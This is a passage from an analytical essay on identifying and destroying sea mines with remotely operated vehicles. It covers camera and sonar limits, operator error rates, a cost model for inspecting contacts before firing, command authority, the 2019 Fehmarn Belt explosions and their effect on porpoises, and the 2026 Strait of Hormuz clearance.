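Ho and colleagues put the limit of useful daylight at about 100 metres, and it is much shallower in murky water. Below that, the operator depends on the vehicle's lamp, whose light is weakened by the water on the way to the object and again on the way back. With c = 1 and a mine 3 metres away, roughly 0.25% of the light would survive the round trip, even if the mine reflected all of it. For a speck of silt half a metre away, the figure is 37%. Each speck returns very little light, but the water weakens that light less, and the many specks together create a bright haze, called backscatter, that can hide the mine. These percentages are rough because some scattered light still reaches the mine.

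Turning up the lamp brightens the mine and the haze in the same proportion, so the contrast stays the same. Gilson adds that particles near the lens can be bright enough to overwhelm the camera's sensor. The usual remedy is to mount the lamp well away from the camera and angle it so that the beam crosses the line of sight near the object, leaving the water just in front of the lens dark. A small disposal vehicle has little room to separate the lamp and camera this way.

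Forward scatter and attenuation can also degrade the picture. In forward scatter, light scatters slightly on its way back from the object and blurs the edges. Attenuation leaves the picture too dim. *Electro-Optic Identification Sensors*, a 1997 US Navy report by Strand, describes targets built for a test tank so that testers could tell which of these effects, including backscatter, had made identification impossible. It helps an operator to know the cause, because more light corrects only dimness. Going closer reduces all three effects, until the vehicle's thrusters stir up the bottom.

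Software can remove some of the haze afterwards, though it may change what the operator sees. *A Revised Underwater Image Formation Model* shows that backscatter and the direct image follow different coefficients. The standard model uses the same coefficient for both, which may explain why colour correction is so often unstable. Gilson's camera offers one enhancement that keeps the natural shadows and another that evens out the light across the picture. An operator using a shadow to judge an object's height would presumably want the first.

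### What a close-range sonar adds

An imaging sonar on the vehicle sends out pulses of sound and plots the echoes by direction and distance. Silt that blocks the camera's view affects the sonar much less, so the operator can steer by sonar until the object is visible on camera. The sonar also measures distance directly from the time the echo takes to return, which an ordinary camera can't do. The operator can use that distance to work out the object's length, and the length of its acoustic shadow to work out its height.

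The width of the sonar beam limits how precisely the operator can measure an object. A beam one degree wide covers about 9 centimetres at a range of 5 metres, which is nearly the whole difference between Nevis's 68-inch and 72-inch objects. Higher frequencies, such as 700 kilohertz, give a better image but shorten the range. Even so, Ho and colleagues describe typical sonar images as jagged and short of fine detail. The images also have no true colour, and the vehicle's movement disturbs them. A smooth surface may return a strong echo in one direction and almost nothing in another, and an object that absorbs sound, such as a coated mine, may not appear at all.

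With a good sonar image, an operator can establish that an object is there, that it matches the contact the ship reported, and that it is, for example, a cylinder 1.8 metres long. This rules out most boulders, but not a length of pipe or a gas bottle of the same size. If the camera shows only haze, an operator who reports a mine based on the sonar is repeating the earlier classification from a shorter distance.

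### Steering and looking at the same time

An operator trying to recognize an object is often steering the vehicle as well. A remotely operated vehicle can move forwards, sideways and vertically, and can pitch, roll and turn. The current pushes it off station, and the operator has to let out enough tether for it to move freely, but not so much that the cable snags. Ho and colleagues also point out that the thrusters can raise silt. In very murky water, the operator can see the object only from close up, and the manoeuvring needed to stay there makes the water murkier.

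Moving closer also reduces how much of an object fits on the screen. Gilson's camera has a domed window that widens its view to 63 degrees along the vehicle's track. At 0.8 metres, half the visible distance when c is 3, it shows just under a metre. An object 1.8 metres long wouldn't fit, so the operator would have to pass along it and combine the views from memory. This could make it hard to identify a boulder with one straight edge, or a mine whose only recognizable fitting is at the far end.

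To combine what the camera shows into a picture of the scene, the operator needs to know which way the vehicle is facing. Ho and colleagues cite measurements on divers, who misjudged their own orientation by about 7 degrees with their heads up and about 30 degrees with their heads down. They expect similar errors from operators who imagine themselves in the vehicle's position. This is a guess and may be pessimistic, since an operator sits upright and can read the vehicle's pitch off an instrument.

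The evidence on instruments is more direct. In a 2006 experiment described in the Canadian review, Donovan and Triggs compared two displays of an underwater vehicle's tilt and roll. One kept the vehicle fixed on the screen and moved the horizon, as most aircraft displays do, and the other kept the horizon fixed and moved the vehicle. Operators did better with either display than with none, and they scored better on several measures of spatial awareness with the fixed horizon. The experiment tested control and orientation, so it doesn't show that the better display would help operators recognize more mines.

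In another experiment in the review, Brayda and colleagues had people drive a land robot along set paths with the camera at different heights. Drivers strayed further from the path when the camera was high, and some failed to recognize a route they had already driven after the camera was moved. This could matter to crews that inspect a mine with one vehicle and send another to destroy it. With SeaFox, the camera height should hardly change between the two runs, but the second vehicle may well approach from another side.

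There is little research on how much piloting the vehicle interferes with recognizing objects on camera. *Comparative assessment of human machine interfaces*, an experiment using a system from the University of Zagreb, compared operators who steered by sight with operators who followed sounds. Steering by sight worked better when it was their only task. Sound guidance had an important advantage when operators also had a second visual task, though it depended heavily on practice. Studying a doubtful object is also a visual task, which is an argument for software that holds the vehicle still, or for a second person at the console whose only job is to study the image.

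A stereo camera might also help. *Improving the Operability of Remotely Operated Vehicles* (1998) reports that pilots in the offshore petroleum industry did significantly better at selected maintenance tasks with a purpose-built one. Seeing depth would probably help with recognition too, but maintenance pilots already know the position and purpose of the structure they are working on, while a mine-disposal operator has to decide what an unknown object is.

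Working conditions vary as widely. Some operators sit in a quiet control room, while others work in an open boat with waves coming over the side. Ho and colleagues suspect that workload peaks when an operator has to handle something delicate, such as a sea mine, while keeping the vehicle steady and watching its other systems, but they had no measurements to support this. Their literature search found only two papers directly about the human side of operating underwater vehicles, and they called for a research programme. In *Exploring EID for Future ROV Capabilities*, Fay, Roberts and Stanton argue from accidents with uncrewed aircraft that mental overload could also be a problem under water, and they too ask for further study.

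### How often operators are right

No known study has measured an error rate on live video from a disposal vehicle. The closest evidence is a US Navy experiment from July 2002, which used still pictures to find out how sharp an image has to be before a person can identify a mine in it. *Electro-Optic Identification Research Program*, by Taylor and Cordes, describes the experiment in detail.

Taylor and Cordes made computer models of 12 objects, some of them mines, and placed each on a real picture of the seabed in nine orientations, seen from directly above. They used each of the 108 resulting greyscale images twice, with different amounts of blur, for a total of 216 pictures spread evenly over six levels of blur. Thirteen observers, a mix of navy personnel and civilian government employees, each first learned to identify at least 95% of the unblurred images correctly. They then had to choose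 which of the 12 objects each blurred picture showed, and Taylor and Cordes corrected the scores for lucky guesses.

They expressed sharpness as the number of cycles a viewer could resolve across the object, where a cycle is one dark stripe and one light stripe. For the width of the object they took the square root of its area in the picture. The results fitted this curve, where N is the number of cycles:

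P(N) = (N/2.1)^1.73 / [1 + (N/2.1)^1.73]

Observers were right half the time at 2.1 cycles and about 85% of the time at 6. They needed around 8.5 cycles to reach 90%, and accuracy improved little beyond that, to about 92% at 10.

For a cylinder 1.8 metres long and half a metre across, seen from the side, the square root of the area is about 0.95 metres. Half the answers would be right if the picture were sharp enough to show stripes 23 centimetres wide, and nine in ten if it showed stripes of 5 or 6 centimetres. Neither picture would be sharp enough to read a serial number, so the observers relied mostly on outline and large features, which were enough because they knew all 12 candidates in advance. Strand had reached a compatible conclusion five years earlier from laser-scanner pictures taken at sea, in which pixels a quarter of an inch across were more than enough for identification.

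Osofsky and Stefanick report a similar test in which trained operators looked at synthetic pictures with noise as well as blur. The probability of a correct identification rose from about 0.4 with 4 resolved bars across the object to 0.95 with 20. If two bars make one cycle, this is close to the navy's curve. The two reports may not be independent, because both date from September 2002 and concern the same sensors, and it isn't clear whether they drew on the same trials. *Probability of identification cycle criterion (N50/N90) for underwater mine target acquisition* (Driggers, Taylor and Krapels, 2007) describes a test of the same design, with eight mines and four other objects.

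Taylor and Cordes's error rate of about 8% for the sharp pictures is an average over all the objects, and it counts mistaking one type of mine for another as an error, just like mistaking a mine for a rock. It therefore doesn't measure the share of mines that operators miss. At sea, confusing two types of mine might not change the order to destroy the object, but mistaking a mine for a rock could lead to the loss of a ship. The results also don't include a false-alarm rate.

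The test was in some ways easier than real identification, because its observers had no vehicle to steer and knew that the answer was one of 12 familiar objects, none of them buried or overgrown. But they had only a single grey picture from above, whereas an operator can drive the vehicle round the object and look at it from the side. A side view would help to distinguish a tyre, a rock and a truncated cone (the shape of some bottom mines), which Taylor and Cordes singled out as hard to tell apart. From above, the three are similar in brightness and differ mainly in relief.

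The observers also weren't allowed to answer that they couldn't tell, although an operator at sea can. HMS *Brocklesby*'s crew, for example, listed two of the mines it had destroyed as unidentified. A navy could measure how operators use that option by laying known objects for an exercise and comparing the operators' reports with what was laid. Minesniper's recordings of the screen and the operator's voice would supply most of the data.

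## When it pays to look before firing

Sending a vehicle to look at a contact takes time, and the operator may still misjudge the object. Firing without looking avoids that delay but uses a round on every contact, including rocks. One way to compare the two is to ask when the information gained by looking is worth the time it takes.

### The cost of each choice

The comparison needs seven quantities. The values below are illustrative, with money in thousands of dollars.

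| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the contact is a mine | varies |
| a | false-alarm rate: how often the operator calls a harmless object a mine | 0.05 |
| b | miss rate: how often the operator calls a mine harmless | 0.02 |
| v | cost of looking | 10 |
| k | cost of a round | 100 |
| h | harm from blowing up a harmless object | 0 |
| L | expected loss from a mine left in place | 10,000 |

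A crew that fires without looking always uses a round, which costs k, and does harm h if the object is harmless, which has probability 1 − p. The expected loss is k + (1 − p)h.

A crew that looks first always pays v. The operator calls the object a mine with probability

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

and the crew then spends a round. With probability (1 − p)a that object is harmless, and the explosion does harm h. With probability pb the operator dismisses a real mine, which costs L. The expected cost is v + qk + (1 − p)ah + pbL.

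Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. Looking first is better when

k(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − a)h > v + pbL

The left side is what a look saves in rounds and damage. The right side is the cost of the look plus the expected loss from mines the operator misses. The rule assumes that every round works and that the crew acts on the operator's report.

Take a contact on a cluttered seabed, with p = 0.05. Then q is 0.0965, the left side is about 90 and the right side is 20, so the crew should look. If p is 0.9, perhaps because someone saw mines going into the water at that spot, q is 0.887. The left side falls to about 11 and the right side rises to 190, so the crew should fire. With these inputs the two choices cost the same when p is about 29%. The turning point moves a long way when a single input changes:

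| Change to the inputs | Firing without looking is better above |
|---|---|
| None | p = 29% |
| A round costs $200,000 | 47% |
| A look costs $50,000 | 15% |
| The false-alarm rate is 30% | 22% |
| The miss rate is 8% | 10% |
| A mine left in place costs $1 million | 75% |
| A mine left in place costs $100 million | 4% |
| Blowing up a harmless object costs $5 million | 96% |

The miss rate and the loss from a missed mine matter most and are the hardest to measure. Taylor and Cordes's observers made errors on about 8% of sharp pictures. If operators at sea missed about 8% of mines, crews would have reason to fire at anything with more than a one-in-ten chance of being a mine.

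The last row could describe a contact beside a gas pipeline. At p = 0.9, each extra dollar of h adds about 9.5 cents to the left side, so looking becomes better once h exceeds roughly $1.9 million. An explosion would damage the pipe whether or not the object was a mine. Counting the damage in both cases lowers the threshold to about $1.6 million, but only because the calculation then oddly counts it as a benefit when the operator overlooks a mine, since that mine doesn't blow up beside the pipe that day.

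### When a look can't change the order

The figure of 190 for the second contact overstates the cost of looking, because it applies only if the crew leaves the object alone when the operator calls it harmless. When p starts at 0.9, an object the operator calls harmless still has a pb/(1 − q), or 16%, chance of being a mine. Leaving it would cost $1.6 million on average, against $100,000 for a round. A sensible officer would fire anyway, and the look would waste only the $10,000 it cost.

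*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), a paper on inspecting structures for hidden damage, gives the general principle that an inspection has value only if it changes the choice of action. With the illustrative inputs, a report of "harmless" should stop the shot only if p was below about 32% beforehand. Above that, the officer should fire whatever the camera shows, and can skip the inspection. For the contact with p = 0.05, the inspection does change the order and is worth up to about $80,000.

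The third choice is to leave the contact alone without looking. The expected loss is then pL, which is the lowest of the three only if p is below about 1 in 650. On a route that ships can easily avoid, L would be much smaller and the crew could leave far more contacts alone.

### Why most of the "mines" may be harmless

The 1996 American manual's example of a shipping channel had 200 harmless contacts, and the calculation in the first section added ten mines. An operator who correctly identifies 98% of mines and 95% of harmless objects, as above, would on average report 9.8 of the mines and ten of the harmless objects as mines. About half of the objects reported as mines would therefore be harmless.

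Bayes' rule gives the chance that an object is a mine once the operator has called it one:

P(mine, given the call) = p(1 − b)/q

If the enemy had laid only two mines in the channel, p would be about 1%. The operator would report about 12 mines and be wrong about ten of them. The false alarms come from the 200 harmless objects, so their number does not depend on how many mines there are.

It would still make sense to fire at all 12 objects. Each has about a one-in-six chance of being a mine, so leaving it would cost about $1.6 million on average. But the commander would think there were six times as many mines as the enemy laid. Reports that an object is harmless are far more reliable here. In the channel with ten mines, only about one in 950 objects dismissed as harmless would be a mine.

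### Prices and times

The illustrative $100,000 for a round matches the price of a SeaFox in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. moving submersibles to Persian Gulf to oppose Iran* (2012). That price is 14 years old, but it is the only unit price I am confident in for any of these vehicles. For Archerfish, HigherGov's *Airborne Mine Neutralization Systems*, a summary of US budget documents, lists a 2026 request of $14.4 million, which covers engineering and support as well as rounds. Army Recognition's *US Navy Upgrades Mine Warfare Capabilities With New Archerfish Neutralizer Contract* (2025) reports a $10.5 million order for explosive rounds and spools of fibre-optic cable. The price of each round also falls as the order gets larger.

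Raytheon's Barracuda is a newer one-shot neutralizer about three feet long. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Raytheon to build unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) with explosive warhead* calls it low-cost and reports an order worth $25.5 million. Seapower's *Raytheon's Barracuda Sea Mine Assassin Progresses in Development* says the company has been building 128 for trials. If the order paid only for those 128, each cost about $200,000, but neither article connects the two figures, and trial models usually cost more than later ones.

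Most of the cost of a look is the time of the ship and its crew. A SeaFox inspection run takes 10 to 12 minutes, according to Marine Technology News, so $10,000 a look implies about $50,000 an hour for the ship and crew, which is a guess. At that rate, the 45 minutes that the 1996 manual allows for a tethered vehicle would cost $37,500. The right side of the rule would then be about 48 for the contact with p = 0.05, still well below 90.

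Looking before firing may add almost no time for some vehicles. A PAP has to carry its camera to the object anyway when it lays its charge. The operator of an armed SeaFox can also look first without a separate run, but holding fire saves the round only if the crew can recover the vehicle.

Kady, Hoch and colleagues simulated the clearance of 100 mines among 400 clutter returns, only some of which were mine-like, in *Efficacy Evaluation of Current and Future Naval Mine Warfare Neutralization Method* (2016). These are their results for a single ship or helicopter. The number of rounds is calculated from their ratio of mines to rounds, and the two error rates are the middle values they assumed.

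| System | Mine-like clutter taken for mines | Rounds that fail | Hours | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AN/SLQ-48, from a ship | 30% | 50% | 98 | 149 |
| SeaFox, from a ship | 30% | 30% | 89 | 129 |
| SeaFox, from a helicopter | 25% | 30% | 79 | 129 |
| Archerfish, from a helicopter | 15% | 10% | 66 | 109 |
| Barracuda, from a helicopter | 15% | 5% | 53 | 104 |

These times are between 32 and 59 minutes per mine, including travel, resupply and time wasted on clutter. They depend on notional inputs because the real ones are classified. In the middle case, for example, launching a vehicle takes ten minutes for every system except Barracuda, which takes seven and a half. False alarms lengthened the mission slightly more than slow launches did.

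The round counts are less useful for choosing between looking and firing. They follow the failure rates so closely that they don't seem to include rounds fired at clutter. They may also be too low. If 30% of SeaFox rounds failed and the crew kept firing until every mine was gone, 100 mines would take about 143 rounds. Kady and colleagues assumed that nobody ever mistakes a mine for clutter, which sets b to zero and removes the main argument against relying on a look.

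*Optimal obstacle placement with disambiguations* (2012) provides one real example of p. It uses a US Navy data set of 39 possible mines, of which 12 were real and 27 were clutter, so p is about 31%, almost exactly at the turning point. With the other illustrative inputs, the two sides of the rule are 66 and 72, too close to favour either choice. Contacts from a ship's sonar might have quite different odds of being real mines.

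L is the chance that a ship hits the mine multiplied by the damage, so an L of $10 million could mean a 10% chance of losing $100 million. In April 1988, for example, a mine in the Persian Gulf tore a hole in the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Mine Gap* (2026). The chance of a strike is harder to estimate. CNA, an American research organization, describes how its analyst Pokrant did so during the 1991 Gulf War. The mine-clearance planners were working in percentages of mines cleared, but the officers planning an assault on Kuwait wanted to know whether their ships would hit a mine. Pokrant combined those percentages with intelligence estimates of where the mines were and how densely the Iraqis had laid them, and with assumptions about how the ships would move.

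### Other models of the same choice

Operations research, the mathematical study of decisions like these, has a large literature on search theory, but it seldom deals with false alarms, according to *Towards Real-Time Search Planning in Subsea Environments* (2017). That paper, written partly at the US Naval Research Laboratory, presents a method for planning a vehicle's search path that accounts for false alarms, misses and uncertainty about the seabed.

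A poor seabed can make both kinds of error worse at once. *Environmental Information Improves Robotic Search Performance* (2016) simulates a mine hunt over three types of bottom. On the best, the sensor detects 95% of objects, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each square searched. On the worst, it detects 65%, with a 40% chance of a false alarm. These rates are for searching, not identification, but if an operator's errors vary as much, the seabed can determine whether the crew should look before firing. At p = 0.05, the best bottom gives about 90 against 35, so the crew should look. The worst gives 59 against 185, so the crew should fire, because an operator who misses 35% of mines can't safely dismiss anything.

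A crew can also take an easier look at a contact before a more demanding one. Davison, in *Operations Research and Machine Learning combine to solve a Harbour Security Problem*, considers a harbour where divers are scarce and an uncrewed vehicle's sonar produces many contacts that may only be rocks. It makes sense there to revisit contacts before sending a diver, because a second visit improves the estimate of p and uses fewer resources than a dive.

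Ships may be able to go round a contact, so that nobody has to destroy it. *Optimal obstacle placement with disambiguations* models a traveller crossing a field of disks, any of which may be a real obstacle or a false one. The traveller can check a disk, but each check counts as extra distance, so the traveller compares that distance with the length of a detour. In the example with the navy's data, a check counts as 5 units on a crossing of 99 units. Kim (2002) studied ships that avoid mines with imperfect sensors and no ability to classify objects, in water that also holds false targets.

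### Scarce rounds, lost time and decoys

The rule assumes that the crew can buy more rounds, but supply may be a tighter limit than money. For the channel with ten mines and 200 harmless objects, firing at everything would take 210 rounds and cost $21 million. Looking first would take about 20 rounds and cost about $6.1 million, including the expected loss from missed mines. The US Navy sent only dozens of SeaFox vehicles to the Gulf in 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times, and deliveries under the Archerfish contract planned for June 2026 would start two years later, HigherGov reports.

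When rounds are scarce, k should be the value of what the round could otherwise do. If each of the last few rounds could destroy a known mine, firing one at a rock might cost millions. At p = 0.9, looking first is better when a round is worth more than about $1.7 million.

Urgency is usually a reason to fire, and delay was expensive in the Strait of Hormuz. Kazianis (2026), in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*, puts the clearance of the transit routes at four and a half months. Stephen reports that war-risk insurance rose to as much as ten times its prewar level, or about $10 million for a typical supertanker. The extra $9 million for one ship would buy 90 SeaFox rounds at the 2012 price.

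Yet firing at everything might not be faster. Suppose that every run in the example channel takes 12 minutes, whether to inspect or to fire, and that a vehicle goes back after each explosion to check the result. Looking first would take about 250 runs, or 50 hours. Firing at everything would take 420 runs, or 84 hours. If the crew skipped the checks with either method, firing at everything would save only about four hours.

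The rule also treats p, a and b as fixed, although an enemy can change all three. Empty barrels lower p, a convincing dummy mine raises a, and a disguised mine raises b. *Robust Information Selection for Hypothesis Testing with Misclassification Penalties* (2025) instead considers an opponent who attacks some of the sensors, and looks for a set that will still perform well afterward. Its naval example has ten sensor platforms and a separate penalty for each way of confusing one type of vessel with another.

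The enemy may also lay more mines after the crew has finished. According to Stephen, the US military said it struck rocket launchers on Iran's Larak Island on 30 August 2026 as they were about to fire mines into the strait. If a cleared lane stays clear for only a few days, destroying one mine prevents less damage, and L should be lower. An enemy who watches the clearance can also adapt to the crew's habits. If the crew blows up every contact, the enemy can use up its rounds cheaply with barrels, but if the crew starts dismissing barrels after a quick look, the enemy has a reason to put mines inside them.

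## Who gives the order, and what else can be ordered

An operator who recognizes a mine on the screen usually needs an order before destroying it. On a minehunter, the order comes from an officer in the operations room or from the captain. Both work within limits that more senior commanders set before the ship reaches the minefield. Public documents describe those limits fairly well but give little detail about the order itself.

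### From the console to the commander

In the Gulf in 1991, Preston steered HMS *Cattistock*'s vehicle but armed the cutting charge only on the mine warfare officer's order. Off Libya in 2011, a petty officer operated HMS *Bangor*'s SeaFox, and the captain publicly defended the decision to destroy two corroded weapons. In these accounts, the operator handles the vehicle, an officer decides when to arm the charge, and the captain is accountable for the decision to destroy. Both ships were British, and other navies may divide the work differently.

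Under US joint doctrine, a mine countermeasures commander controls the mine-clearing ships, helicopters and underwater teams in an area. A large operation may have several of these commanders, with a mine warfare commander coordinating them. The mine warfare commander advises the operation's overall navy commander, who reports to the joint force commander. When troops land from the sea, the amphibious task force commander takes responsibility for mine warfare offshore.

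Some decisions have to be made above ship level because no single ship has the information needed. A helicopter towing influence gear may set off mines while another unit's divers are in the water nearby, so the area commander has to keep the two apart. In a multinational clearance, the national forces must at least agree on areas and communications to avoid endangering one another.

Before any mine is found, senior commanders also give the mine countermeasures commander an area, a mission, and a maximum acceptable risk to the clearing force. The commander then chooses a specific objective based on the mission. Exploration only has to establish whether there are any mines. Reconnaissance estimates their number and types and the edges of the field. A breakthrough opens a channel in the time available, often for a landing. Attrition limits the danger to ships that continue to use the water.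 Clearing removes as many mines as possible, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Each objective could lead to a different order for the same mine. A crew on reconnaissance might identify it, report it and move on, while a crew clearing mines would destroy it. In a breakthrough, the crew might leave it alone if it lay just outside the channel.

The US Navy passes these instructions down in written messages. A standing message on mine warfare applies to the whole navy, and regional fleet commanders add to it. Before an operation, the mine countermeasures commander normally receives a tasking message and may write another for the ships and teams. Crews report their results at intervals the commander chooses. Any authority a captain has to destroy mines without asking again presumably comes from these messages, which the navy doesn't normally publish. NATO has a separate handbook on mine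 countermeasures operations, which doesn't appear to be public either.

Under public American doctrine, the decision to lay mines typically belongs to a combatant commander, who runs all US forces in a region, or to someone more senior. The doctrine has no matching rule for destroying a single enemy mine. The difference makes sense, since a new minefield threatens every ship that enters it, while destroying an enemy mine usually makes the water safer. Commanders therefore probably delegate the order to the ship or team at the mine, perhaps with exceptions for unfamiliar types of mine or sensitive places.

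Delegation would save a modest amount of time. In the example channel with ten mines and 200 harmless objects, the crew would identify about 20 objects as mines during about 50 hours of vehicle runs. If a distant commander took 15 minutes to approve each explosion, the job would take five hours longer. During each wait, a one-shot neutralizer would have to hold its position on battery power. The distant commander would also have to judge from a description or a relayed picture, and so would probably know less about the object than the person requesting approval.

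### What else the officer can order

An officer who is sure that an object is a mine can still choose among several orders. Each requires different information.

| Order | What the officer needs to know besides what the object is |
|---|---|
| Destroy it in place | What the blast could reach, such as divers, pipelines, other mines and wildlife |
| Mark it and send ships another way | Whether the other route is deep enough and free of mines, and whether this mine will stay put |
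| Recover it for study | Whether its type or settings are unfamiliar, whether it has switches against handling, and whether divers can work at that depth |
| Move it | Whether the explosive and firing mechanism will tolerate handling, and where the mine can go |
| Wait | Whether the danger grows with time, which ships will pass meanwhile, and what will be easier later |

Intelligence staff know whether a mine is a new type, disposal specialists can judge an old explosive, and civilian authorities know about pipelines and protected species. The camera operator can supply little of this information, so a captain has more reason to ask before firing when the mine is less routine.

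If a minefield lies off the main routes, it may be best to warn ships and send them around it. Navies can prepare by planning and surveying a network of routes in peacetime. In a crisis, the area commander may open only some of them, which leaves less water to clear. Ships that have to cross mined water can lighten their load to ride higher over contact mines, post extra lookouts, slow down to reduce the pressure drop beneath them, or use equipment that weakens their magnetic field. The right precaution depends on the type of mine. For example, riding higher gives little protection against a magnetic sensor.

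Recovering a mine is slow and dangerous, but taking it apart can reveal its settings and any modifications. A sweeping crew could use that information to imitate the right kind of ship, or to allow for a ship counter. Every crew in the area benefits but only the divers take the risk, so a captain thinking only of the ship's own safety would probably blow the mine up. This is a good reason for a more senior commander to reserve the decision on unfamiliar mines, as long as the instruction reaches the crew before they fire.

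Moving a mine can spare a pipeline or a reef, and it's a reasonable choice when the firing mechanism has failed and the explosive is stable. But age can drain the battery and rust away the switch while making some explosives easier to set off. Waiting is therefore risky too, because a mine that no longer responds to ships may be getting more dangerous for the people who eventually have to handle it.

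### The Fehmarn Belt, 2019

Between 28 and 31 August 2019, a NATO mine-clearing group that included the German navy blew up 42 British bottom mines from the Second World War in a nature reserve in the Fehmarn Belt, a busy strait between Germany and Denmark. In *Auswirkungen der Sprengungen von Seeminen im Naturschutzgebiet „Fehmarnbelt“ Ende August 2019*, Wölfing, Liebschner and colleagues (2020) put the explosive in each mine at 275 to 425 kilograms, or roughly 12 to 18 tonnes altogether. They work for the Federal Agency for Nature Conservation, which manages the reserve. In the dispute that followed, the agency, the government and its critics all accepted that the objects were mines.

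The German authorities had known about most of the mines for three years. The German federal government's *Sprengungen von Munitionsaltlasten und Kampfmitteln in Meeresschutzgebieten*, a November 2019 reply to questions from Green members of parliament, reports that the waterways office in Lübeck located about 80 contacts in 2016, of which 41 proved to be British mines. The disposal service of the neighbouring German state of Schleswig-Holstein treated 24 of them with explosives. Later work raised the number of identified mines to 46, of which 42 had been destroyed by the time of the reply.

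The state service had wanted to lift mines out of the water. According to an October 2020 answer from the German government, the service used a charge on a mine in 2016 to separate the main explosive from the firing section. The whole mine detonated, and the service stopped work on that type. An expert report of March 2017 found that the explosive was crystallizing with age and becoming more sensitive to knocks.

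#### Who decided

The members of parliament asked about the chain of command. The government replied that the waterways administration has no power of approval over a NATO mine-clearing group's exercises, and that the administration's Lübeck office had been involved before the explosions. It did not identify the officer who gave the order. It said that specialists in the munition concerned choose the method case by case, and it had said in its earlier reply that those specialists were at the scene.

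Even the nationality of the person who gave each order is unclear. The environment ministry, BMUV, attributes the explosions to the German navy, while Wölfing and colleagues attribute them to the NATO group with German participation. The conservation agency received firing times only for the German unit, and its table lists 23 firings. Other countries' ships presumably fired the remaining 19 charges, perhaps on their own captains' orders.

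*Beachtung des Artenschutzes bei Sprengungen von Altmunition durch die Bundeswehr*, the German government's April 2021 reply to the Left party, states the general rule that the armed forces clear old munitions in German territorial waters only when another authority asks for help, and that the requesting authority remains responsible for involving conservation officials. The Fehmarn mines lay farther out, in Germany's exclusive economic zone, so the rule doesn't settle who was responsible for them.

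#### The porpoises

People found 41 dead harbour porpoises on Schleswig-Holstein's Baltic coast that autumn. The five previous years averaged about 33, but with a range from 16 to 55, so the total alone is weak evidence. Ursula Siebert's team at the University of Veterinary Medicine Hannover examined 24 of the animals, choosing those in good enough condition. These are the causes of death that Wölfing and colleagues report:

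| Cause of death | Porpoises |
|---|---|
| Suspected blast or acoustic injury | 8 |
| Suspected blast injury and capture in a net | 1 |
| Suspected blast injury and a blunt blow | 1 |
| Other causes | 12 |
| Unclear | 2 |

The injuries included tiny fractures in one of the middle-ear bones, dislocated ear bones, and bleeding in the fatty tissue that porpoises use for hearing and echolocation. A deafened porpoise may fail to notice a net or a boat, which could explain the two mixed cases.

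Wölfing and colleagues nevertheless concluded that they could not clearly link the injuries to the August explosions. The examined animals had washed up as late as 24 November, and recorders in the reserve picked up other very loud impulses that month, almost certainly from more explosions. Few carcasses from the first weeks were fresh enough to examine, and animals that died immediately might have drifted to Denmark. The German broadcaster DW's *Germany* (2020) goes further than the agency's findings by treating at least eight deaths as a confirmed result of the clearance.

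The evidence that the explosions exposed living porpoises to harmful noise is better. The agency's limit for protecting their hearing is a sound exposure level, which measures the energy in a pulse, of 160 decibels. Nearly all the explosions exceeded this limit as far as 20 kilometres away. The agency's two recorders overloaded in 34 of their 36 measurements, so the true levels in those 34 were higher than recorded. An acoustic study for BfN, the conservation agency, estimates that such explosions can cause ear injuries at 0.8 to 4 kilometres and permanent hearing loss at 3 to 11 kilometres. Click detectors picked up porpoises within 15 minutes of at least five of the 23 German explosions.

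The navy had tried to drive animals away for an hour before each explosion, partly with small charges. Its lookouts saw no marine mammals during the operation, which shows that a visual search from a ship is weak evidence that porpoises are absent. An animal close to a mine might have had to swim 11 kilometres in that hour to avoid permanent hearing loss.

#### Whether the mines could have waited

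The conservation agency normally prefers to take munitions ashore, or at least move them somewhere less sensitive, but it accepted that these mines were too dangerous to lift or tow. It also recommends a bubble curtain, a ring of rising air bubbles that weakens the sound of an explosion. The government answered that navy ships cannot produce one, and that laying the equipment would have endangered lives because other mines nearby were buried, overgrown or still unlocated.

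The remaining issue was the timing, because late August falls within the porpoise breeding season and more mothers with calves gather around the Fehmarn Belt than anywhere else in the German Baltic. The government argued that the NATO group's presence offered an immediate chance to remove a threat to life on a busy shipping route. The members of parliament objected that mines found in 2016 could hardly be an emergency in 2019.

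What happened to the last four mines favours the objection. In November 2019 the government intended to destroy them too, but a year later it was still waiting for new guidelines from a joint working group. The comparison isn't exact, because four mines are less of a threat than 46 and the explosive grows more sensitive every year. Even so, the government had a much better case for destroying the mines than for destroying them that August.

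The government also said in 2019 that the navy had followed its own rules on protected species, seasons and zones. If so, a crew could follow those rules and still set off 42 large explosions in a porpoise reserve during the breeding season. German law requires federal authorities to inform conservation officials of such plans and let them comment. When the members of parliament wrote that nobody had done so, the government did not dispute it. It answered that public safety and conservation must be weighed in each case, but the officials who knew most about the porpoises apparently had no chance to contribute.

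In October 2020, public prosecutors in Kiel were investigating the explosions. By April 2021, the navy had suspended training explosions in German waters and was buying "seal scarers", devices that drive animals away with unpleasant sounds. NATO had not blown up any more old munitions there since the Fehmarn operation.

Maser and Strehse (2020), in *Don't Blast*, object to blowing up old munitions in place at any time of year, because it increases the hazards to the sea and to people who eat seafood. They also describe corroding cases that leak toxic chemicals, so leaving a mine alone does some harm too. The choice of what to do with a mine will come up often. *Current species protection does not serve its porpoise*, a review of threats to Baltic porpoises, estimates that the two world wars left about 175,000 mines in the Baltic, many of them probably still on the bottom. It expects more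 explosions as developers survey sites for wind farms.

### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The main disputes in the Strait of Hormuz were about how many mines there had been and which waters were safe. Iran said it had mined international and Omani waters after the war began in February 2026. In April, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the region, announced that underwater drones would help clear a passage.

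The fullest public account is Stephen's summary of the *Financial Times* report. Small teams of navy divers and SEALs worked from inflatable boats, and robotic craft were available as an alternative. Stephen doesn't say how many mines the divers destroyed or how many, if any, the robotic craft did. There were no reports of American casualties.

#### How many mines there were

The International Maritime Organization's estimate of about 80 mines dates from June. The only confirmed sighting, by the Pakistani survey vessel, was in May. By early September maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes, although Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed on 31 August that a supertanker had hit two mines on a route the Guards had not authorized.

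The number of mines the Americans identified and destroyed would give a minimum for the number laid, but Stephen doesn't give it. The number of explosions would be less useful, because many could have been set off against objects that weren't mines. With only one public sighting, the figure of 80 could be close to the truth or far too high.

#### What was clear

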